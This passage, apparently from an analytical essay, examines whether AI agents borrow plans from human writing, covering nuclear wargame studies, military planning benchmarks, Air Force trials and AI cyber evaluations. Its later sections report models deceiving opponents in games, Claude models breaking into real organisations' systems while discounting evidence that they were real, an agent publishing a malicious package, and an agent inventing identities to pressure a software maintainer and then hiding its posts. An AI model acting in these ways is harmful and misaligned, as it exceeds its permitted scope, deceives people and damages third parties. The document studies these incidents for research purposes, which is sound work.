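Payne loosely based the states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while State Beta has a much larger army and an erratic leader. He adapted the moves from the strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 described conflict as a ladder with 44 rungs. Payne's ladder has 30 rungs, which run from complete surrender through sanctions, ground war and a tactical nuclear strike to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Each rung has a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models receive only a description in words.

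Every turn has three stages:

1. The model assesses the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own judgment.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces a move and then chooses one, which may be different.

Both sides move at the same time, so neither sees the other's announcement or choice beforehand. The side that chose the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Both sides also lose forces. At nuclear levels there is a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that raises a side's move by one to three rungs, and only that side knows it was an accident.

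In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to a tactical nuclear strike or beyond. In 16 games, at least one side threatened the other's cities or went further. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's move to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involve giving something up.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. The deadlines reversed which model won. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

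| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Games with a deadline (won–lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three that had a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond moving nuclear weapons forward, and its opponents took advantage of this. When there was a deadline, it escalated to at least a tactical strike in every game.

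The rules explain much of the change. In one scenario, whoever held more territory at the end of turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on that turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", and won with a tactical nuclear strike. The strike was sensible in the game because the game, unlike a real crisis, had a last turn, after which Claude couldn't retaliate.

Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. In one scenario, he told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated. That could make a model more aggressive with or without a deadline.

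### Forecasting the opponent

The forecasts are relevant to step 3 of the sceptic's argument, the claim that language models cannot simulate, because much of simulating a crisis is predicting what the other side will do. The forecast errors below are in points on Payne's ladder.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
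| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but these figures are hard to interpret. The lower rungs are close together, so a model that forecast border raids (50 points) when its opponent launched an all-out conventional war (100 points) was still within 50 points. The figures also have no baseline. A simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move, might have done nearly as well.

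The models did worst when an opponent changed its behavior. In one 12-turn game, Claude had almost won by turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve and expected a demonstration explosion at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast another threat and lost to a nuclear attack. The NetHack agents made a similar mistake when they ate rotten food despite knowing it was dangerous.

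It is also unclear whether forecasting helped the models choose better moves. Claude forecast best and won the most games overall. Payne takes this as a sign that forecasting helped, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Nguyen and colleagues tested desktop agents with and without look-ahead, but every model in Payne's game made a forecast first, so Payne's results don't include a similar comparison.

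### Schelling and Kahn, or the instructions?

Payne finds support in the games for several classic theories. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a threat works only if the other side believes it, and that seeming a little irrational can help. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how leaders misread one another and drift into conflicts neither wanted. Payne's models wrote about credibility, escalation ladders and dangerous spirals, and he thinks they probably picked up this reasoning from human writing, including the literature on strategy.

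That would make the games a good example of borrowing, but Payne supplied many of these ideas himself:

- Before every move, each model had to rate whether its opponent's announcements matched its actions and whether it carried out its threats. Payne then counts references to credibility, such as Claude's 9.2 per game, as evidence of Schelling's ideas.
- Payne described Beta's leader as known for unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing. Gemini, playing Beta, called its reputation for unpredictability a tool.
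- In the scenarios about a rising power, models reasoned in every game that they had to act before their chance passed. Claude cited the scenario as its source for this.
- The instructions mentioned "escalation control" and "action rung", though Payne did not explain Kahn's theory.

Payne answers that the models behaved very differently with the same instructions, whichever state they played, so the instructions cannot have determined the outcome. That is a good reply to the claim that the models were following a Cold War script. It doesn't show where their strategic vocabulary came from, since they could all have taken it from the instructions and used it differently.

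Claude's use of announcements looks like better evidence, because Payne didn't ask for it. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the highest levels, 60% of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, but some of the pattern would appear even without a strategy. He counts an action as a match if it falls within 50 points of the announcement, which is much easier at the bottom of the ladder, where neighbouring rungs are often 10 points apart, than near the top, where most gaps are at least 100. He also groups the results by what Claude did, and a very high action leaves far more room for the announcement to be below it than above it.

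By contrast, Payne says Claude's refusal to start an all-out nuclear war must have come from its own reasoning. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them, and Payne says no explicit rule in its training data makes this distinction. He had no way to check that. The difference between threatening to hurt someone and doing it is also one of Schelling's main subjects, so Claude could easily have borrowed the idea.

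Jervis's theory fits the games best as a description of the models' mistakes. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, apparently because GPT-5.2 would not have done so on purpose. Jervis warned against this kind of misreading. If the models learned his theory in training, that did not prevent the error.

### Where does the escalation come from?

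Researchers had seen language models escalate before. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and how the scenario was presented affected them strongly. They also failed to allow for differences between opponents. Those models are long out of date. Payne's models did describe different opponents in quite different ways, but Payne had no human players to compare them with.

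Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text. Schelling, Kahn and their successors wrote mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer people have written about how to end a nuclear war early or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training corpus. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly for the benefit of future models.

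Secrecy skews histories of war and crime in a similar way. Such a bias could plausibly affect models' behavior, since Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by changing the portrayal of AI in the training text. But Panda and Reddie offer no experiment on nuclear texts, and they call their account plausible and uncertain.

Payne gives more weight to later training, in which people rate a model's answers. He suspects that this training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat outweighed this effect. Even then, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne can't confirm his hypothesis because he has no access to OpenAI's training details. Panda and Reddie credit him with the idea that this training makes models escalate, which is closer to the opposite of what he suggests.

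The set-up of the game is a third possible cause. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game about two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a long-standing border dispute. They let the models set their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The models avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. When Red was finally given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear strikes.

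Giving Red an objective made a more obvious difference than giving it more weapons, which had no clear effect. League and Dawson therefore suggest that escalation depends on the objectives in a game, not on the model's disposition. However, they ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out the training-text explanation. They also don't know whether their first two games were so much calmer than Payne's because of the missing objective or the freely written moves.

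Payne's scoring gives their suggestion some support. The side on the higher rung gains territory, so a side that makes a concession loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much. That may be why no model ever made a concession. The scoring may also help explain why nuclear threats deterred so little, since backing down makes losing more likely. After a move at nuclear level, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

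These explanations are compatible. An objective can give a model a reason to escalate, Cold War writing can show it how, and later training can affect how long it holds back. Researchers could distinguish these effects by training one model with nuclear strategy texts and another without, then having both play League and Dawson's three games. If both models escalated once they had an objective, the texts would matter less than Panda and Reddie think.

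The answer also matters for the borrowed-plan reply, because a model that escalates only when it has something to win is choosing means to an end. That is much closer to planning than copying a habit of escalation from its training texts, whether or not it suits the model's situation.

### Four bridges and an enemy that stays put

Military planning allows a more direct test of borrowing, because researchers can give a model doctrine and see how its plan turns out. In *COA-GPT* (COA stands for "course of action"), Goecks and Waytowich (2024) did this with GPT-4 Turbo at the US Army's research laboratory.

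The test used a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which a force of 16 units, mostly tanks, had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and capture an objective on the far side. The model received the mission, the coordinates of the bridges and the exact position of every unit on both sides. It then wrote a plan that gave each of its own units one command, either to move to a place and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy. The game carried out these commands until the battle ended, and the model could not change them.

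The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy destroyed, and fell by 10 for each unit lost and each retreat across a bridge. The researchers had each version of the system write five plans and ran every plan ten times.

The model, working from text alone, scored higher on average than programs that had learned the battle by practice, one of which needed 112,000 simulated battles. When a person commented on its plans before the battle, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. But it lost more of its own units than the other programs did, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because the expert and the programs could give new orders throughout the battle.

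The model wrote a workable plan in seconds without trying out alternatives, as a defender of borrowing would hope, although it may have done some predicting internally. But the doctrine probably contributed very little to the plan. It consisted of a few sentences that name six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. Nothing in them explains how or when to attempt an envelopment, so the model must have relied on what it had learned in training. The experiment didn't include a run without the doctrine, which would have shown whether the doctrine helped.

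The human comments were much more specific. In the first round, the person told the model to send both aircraft against the enemy's aircraft. In the second, the person assigned one bridge to the scout and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. The model borrowed these important parts of its plans from someone who could see the map.

The enemy was also unusually predictable, with no commander who could respond. Its ground units took up fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, and its aircraft flew the same patrol throughout. The battle therefore couldn't test Moltke's warning about first contact.

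*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical problems from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The researchers discarded any problem that a model seemed to recognise from its training data. The quality of the models' decisions fell sharply in difficult terrain and when one side was much stronger. It also fell when the researchers withheld information, and real commanders have to decide without exact positions. Removing the names makes it harder for a model to repeat what a particular commander did, but the model can still borrow general tactics.

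### Stating the problem before solving it

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests *mission analysis*, which comes before any course of action in American military doctrine. At this stage, a staff reads everything about the situation and works out what the problem is. It lists its tasks, the limits on what it may do, the facts, the assumptions, the risks and whatever the commander still needs to find out. A mistake here can spoil every plan that follows.

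Military planning experts wrote ten fictional crises for the test, which appeared in October. In one, the United States has declared a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians, and its staff must also prepare for a possible regime change. Each crisis comes with 10 to 12 documents, some of which contain unconfirmed reports or conflicting figures. The models had to write a brief of no more than 3,000 words. They got a list of the twelve steps of mission analysis, so they didn't have to remember the procedure.

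The experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the briefs. Most are things that a good brief should contain, worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on their importance. The rest are specific mistakes, which cost 5 or 9 points. The score is

score = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / (points for all requirements)

Suppose a crisis had three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one possible mistake that deducts 9 points. A brief that met the first two requirements and avoided the mistake would score 14/16, or 0.875. If it met all three but made the mistake, it would score 7/16, or about 0.44.

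Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest of the 20 models, at 0.574, and got 62% of the items right. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.485. With only ten crises, the differences between models with adjacent ranks are too small to mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on Corrêa and colleagues' puzzles but came 17th here, with 0.340, on a task that required it to identify what mattered without being told.

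The models met 58% of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer something no document stated. Their results also varied a good deal from step to step.

| Step of mission analysis | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the force must or may not do | 72% |
| Purpose of the higher command | 66% |
| Restated mission | 55% |
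| Known facts | 49% |
| Risks | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Points where the commander will have to decide | 38% |
| Information the commander will need | 31% |

At least 60% of the failures were omissions. In the Cuban crisis, for example, one document lists seven governments that might help. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners", so a reader would not know which embassies to call. The same brief listed the regime's weaknesses and called for evidence of the killings to be released, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

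The briefs also contained between three and five of the listed mistakes on average. A typical mistake was treating an uncertain report as an established fact. Among the steps with enough listed mistakes to judge, the models made them most often in the section on known facts, 44% of the time.

The models had the procedure and probably knew the doctrine behind it, so they could produce a brief with all the right headings, but they were much worse at working out what to put under each heading. The two weakest steps in the table both require looking ahead to the decisions the situation will require, which fits the sceptic's view that adaptation needs prediction. Allowing longer briefs raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078, so some omissions came from lack of space. Having the models reason for longer made no consistent difference.

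How bad these scores are is hard to judge, because no people wrote briefs for comparison. A planning team would need a week or more per brief and might also leave out a great deal. Another language model graded the briefs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that it agreed with four trained planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another, which was only moderately. The test also stops before anyone proposes a plan.

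### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH. The second, in July 2025, involved choosing the best available weapon for each target. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three.

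Some of the machine plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example from a general on the programme, in which the software chose a weapon that was reasonable for the target, but cloud that day would have interfered with its infrared sensor. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people overall, after only two weeks of development. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single correction would have raised this to more than 90%.

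The third experiment, that autumn, involved fuller plans, such as how to route a bomber and which aircraft should support it. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

The Air Force has not said whether these tools were language models. DefenseScoop describes the tools in the second experiment as software that ranks the available weapons, which doesn't require a language model. Some teams do appear to have used language models. Henley mentions precautions against the false statements that they sometimes produce, and Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* describes one company's DASH system, which combined language models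 with other software. But the Air Force did not name the company behind the 97% result or explain how its tool worked. Without knowing whether language models were involved, we can't treat either that result or the infrared mistake as evidence of how well they plan.

The comparison with people was also less even than it looks, because it sets the best of several tools against people's typical performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explains that the organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which many of the people could not keep in their heads. The company with the best tool had reworked this material beforehand so that its software could use it.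 Weather had spoiled a plan in the second experiment, but it affected the third only when the organisers announced an effect such as a closed airfield.

Nobody flew any of the missions, so the 97% measures only whether evaluators thought the plans were viable. Ohlund said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute, and that none of the tools was ready for real use.

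## Does security writing give agents attacks they could not have worked out?

The Air Force's evaluators could only judge whether a plan looked viable. An agent that plans a break-in can usually try it and often learns within seconds whether it worked. It also doesn't need to recruit anyone, because at a command line it can type anything a human intruder can.

The texts are also unusually good. People who find a flaw in a program normally tell its maker, who writes a patch to fix it. Many flaws then go into a public database, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that defenders know what to fix. Each entry becomes less useful to attackers after publication, as users install the patch. But many users are slow to install it, and until they do, anyone can read about a flaw in their systems.

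Researchers can therefore measure borrowing quite directly, by giving an agent the same flaw with and without its published description.

### With and without the description

Fang, Bindu and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4 in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). They collected 15 real flaws, nearly all from the public database, and set up the affected software on isolated machines. The agent had a web browser, a command line and a few other tools.

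GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts when it had the description, but just one (7%) without it. Nine other models exploited none, even with the description.

The database had published 11 of the flaws after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those. It must have learned about those nine from the descriptions it was given, much as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biology questions from a summary. But many of the published descriptions give no step-by-step instructions, and one successful attack took 100 steps, 70 of them to navigate a complicated website. So GPT-4 borrowed the most important fact from the description and worked out most of the steps itself.

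Besides telling GPT-4 where to look, the description probably explained the flaw well enough for GPT-4 to exploit it. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw were the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four, though five cases is a very small sample.

The difference between 87% and 7% measures only what the agent borrowed from the description it was given. Without a description, GPT-4 still began by listing standard kinds of attack, which it knew from training, so the 7% doesn't show what a model could do if nobody had ever written about security.

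### Flaws that nobody had described

GPT-4's result is now out of date. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up in which teams of agents that passed messages to one another exploited flaws without a published description. Models from 2026 have gone much further.

High scores on security benchmarks don't by themselves show that security writing gives agents attacks they could not have worked out. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting one, and most of the benchmarks it compiles mainly measure exploiting. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real flaws and gives the model a description of each.

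Real software is a better test of whether agents can find flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own programs. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some flaws Mythos Preview found had remained for years in heavily tested software.

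Epoch AI is more cautious about how much of this was due to the new model. Spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos Preview was far ahead of its predecessors at finding flaws, but they don't cast doubt on whether models can find flaws nobody has described. If anything, they suggest that earlier models could already do so.

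Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found any entirely new classes of flaw. We would expect this of a model that had learned the familiar kinds of mistake from human writing and could recognise them in new places. Most human researchers presumably work the same way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had several of them look for weaknesses in its own computing platform. At a cost of less than £150, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The route needed five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. No text could have described the whole route, because it depended on how AISI had set up its own machines, but its parts were probably familiar.

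Results on current commercial products are also improving quickly. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports results on tasks with no planted flaw and no set route. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 15%.

### Attacks with many steps

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for testing whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. In the earlier ranges, experts arranged the weaknesses in a chain, so the designers knew a route existed. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

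In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

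A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. By the horizon formula, accuracy per step only has to rise from about 96% to 98% for the success rate over 32 steps to go from three in ten to six in ten.

These networks had no defenders, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The agents also started with access to the network, which a real intruder has to obtain first.

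AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. That model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

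The models' method matters more here than their speed. They had an objective but no instructions for reaching it. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Designing an experiment involves predicting what will happen if the hypothesis is true, so this behaviour is hard to reconcile with the sceptic's claim that language models cannot simulate. LeCun's exception for manipulating symbols would cover this behaviour, but it would also cover nearly everything an attacker does in computer security.

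The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Automatic protection was running, but no security staff were watching. AISI had turned off one important set of protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones first, which AISI had not intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.

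So by late 2026 the best models often don't need a description of the particular flaw. They still use what they learned in training about how systems work and how people have attacked them, and none of these tests separates this knowledge from the models' own reasoning.

### An espionage campaign with borrowed tools

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them.

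Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. It relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools that security professionals use to test defences. The group's own code mostly connected Claude to these tools. So Claude borrowed both the methods and the programs that carried out much of the work, like the SkillsBench agents whose skills came with programs.

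People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, and Claude needed their approval before attacking a network it had explored, using stolen passwords or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked on an intrusion for one to four hours, and a human operator reviewed it in two to ten minutes. The group's software also divided each attack into small tasks, tracked progress and moved Claude from one phase to the next. Much of the plan therefore came from outside the model. The campaign is good evidence that an agent can execute borrowed methods against real targets, but weak evidence that it could have organised the campaign alone.

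The operators also hid from Claude what it was taking part in. They said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and each small task looked harmless by itself.

Claude also made false claims, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle was modest, because trying a password takes a second. Checking a report that a colonel has agreed to join a coup would be slower and much more dangerous.

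### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In each case, the model was doing an exercise that involved breaking into a practice machine and retrieving a hidden piece of information. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

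Anthropic first said that the models seemed to believe the real systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It now thinks the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, in ways that favoured carrying on with the task.

The three models Anthropic studied closely went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped the attack, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

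Claude Mythos 5 did the most worrying things. It published a malicious package in a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. When the researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

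Mythos 5 could apparently read the evidence correctly. When the researchers showed separate copies of it the same results one at a time, without the rest of the episode, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in NetHack, except that here other people suffered the consequences.

In the planning formula, these models were wrong about s(t), the present state. A perfect world model would not have helped them, because its predictions of s(t+1) would have started from the wrong state. But the mistake did not make the attacks fail, because the same commands work on a practice machine and a real one. Mythos 5 wrote several times that its next step would work in either case. An agent can therefore badly misread its circumstances and still do harm, as long as its plan doesn't depend on the part it misreads.

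This supports LeCun's own warning that acting without predicting the consequences might be dangerous. It makes the sceptic's argument less reassuring but doesn't contradict it, because that argument is about catastrophes an agent causes deliberately, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise.

Newer models behave somewhat better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

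### When the target is a person

Agents in another set of tests tried to manipulate people. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code.

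The trick has a well-known precedent. In 2024 it emerged that someone had planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a file-compression program, after apparently fake accounts had pressed its maintainer to accept help. The agent may have borrowed the idea from reports of that case, but if so, it did not copy the long preparation. The XZ attacker made useful contributions for more than two years before planting the code, whereas all the behaviour AISI describes took place within four days.

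The agents' attempts to deceive people failed, while several of the purely technical break-ins in Anthropic's incidents succeeded. Nobody designed the two sets of cases as a comparison, and AISI stresses that the margin was sometimes narrow. Still, people are plausibly harder targets for an agent that relies on quick trials. A machine that rejects a password is usually just as easy to attack afterwards, unlike a guard who has spotted a forged pass.

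The main reason to be careful about applying the security results to politics or war is that an agent attacking software can try again. Fang and colleagues arrived at 87% by counting a flaw as exploited if GPT-4 succeeded at least once in five attempts. GPT-4's success rate on a single attempt was 40%, which is the relevant figure for a plotter who gets only one chance. AISI can restart Zero Energy from the same state for another $168, but nobody can return a government to its earlier state after a failed coup. Feedback is also slower in politics, since a plotter may not find out whether a general will keep his promise to stay in barracks until the day of the coup.

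Online fraud and election influence are somewhere in between, since an agent can approach thousands of strangers, most of whom will never discuss it with each other. Espionage and sabotage also overlap directly with security, because an agent that can break into a ministry's network can steal its plans or shut down its telephones, both of which would be useful in a war. The officers who no longer receive their orders by phone would be harder to deal with than the telephones, because they may follow their old orders, wait, or drive to headquarters to ask.

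An agent in politics would also need good texts more than an agent in security does. GPT-6.2 Astra didn't need a written route into Zero Energy because it could run experiments. A plotter who can't experiment has to rely much more on what other people have written, which on this subject is coup handbooks and memoirs rather than a database of tested flaws.
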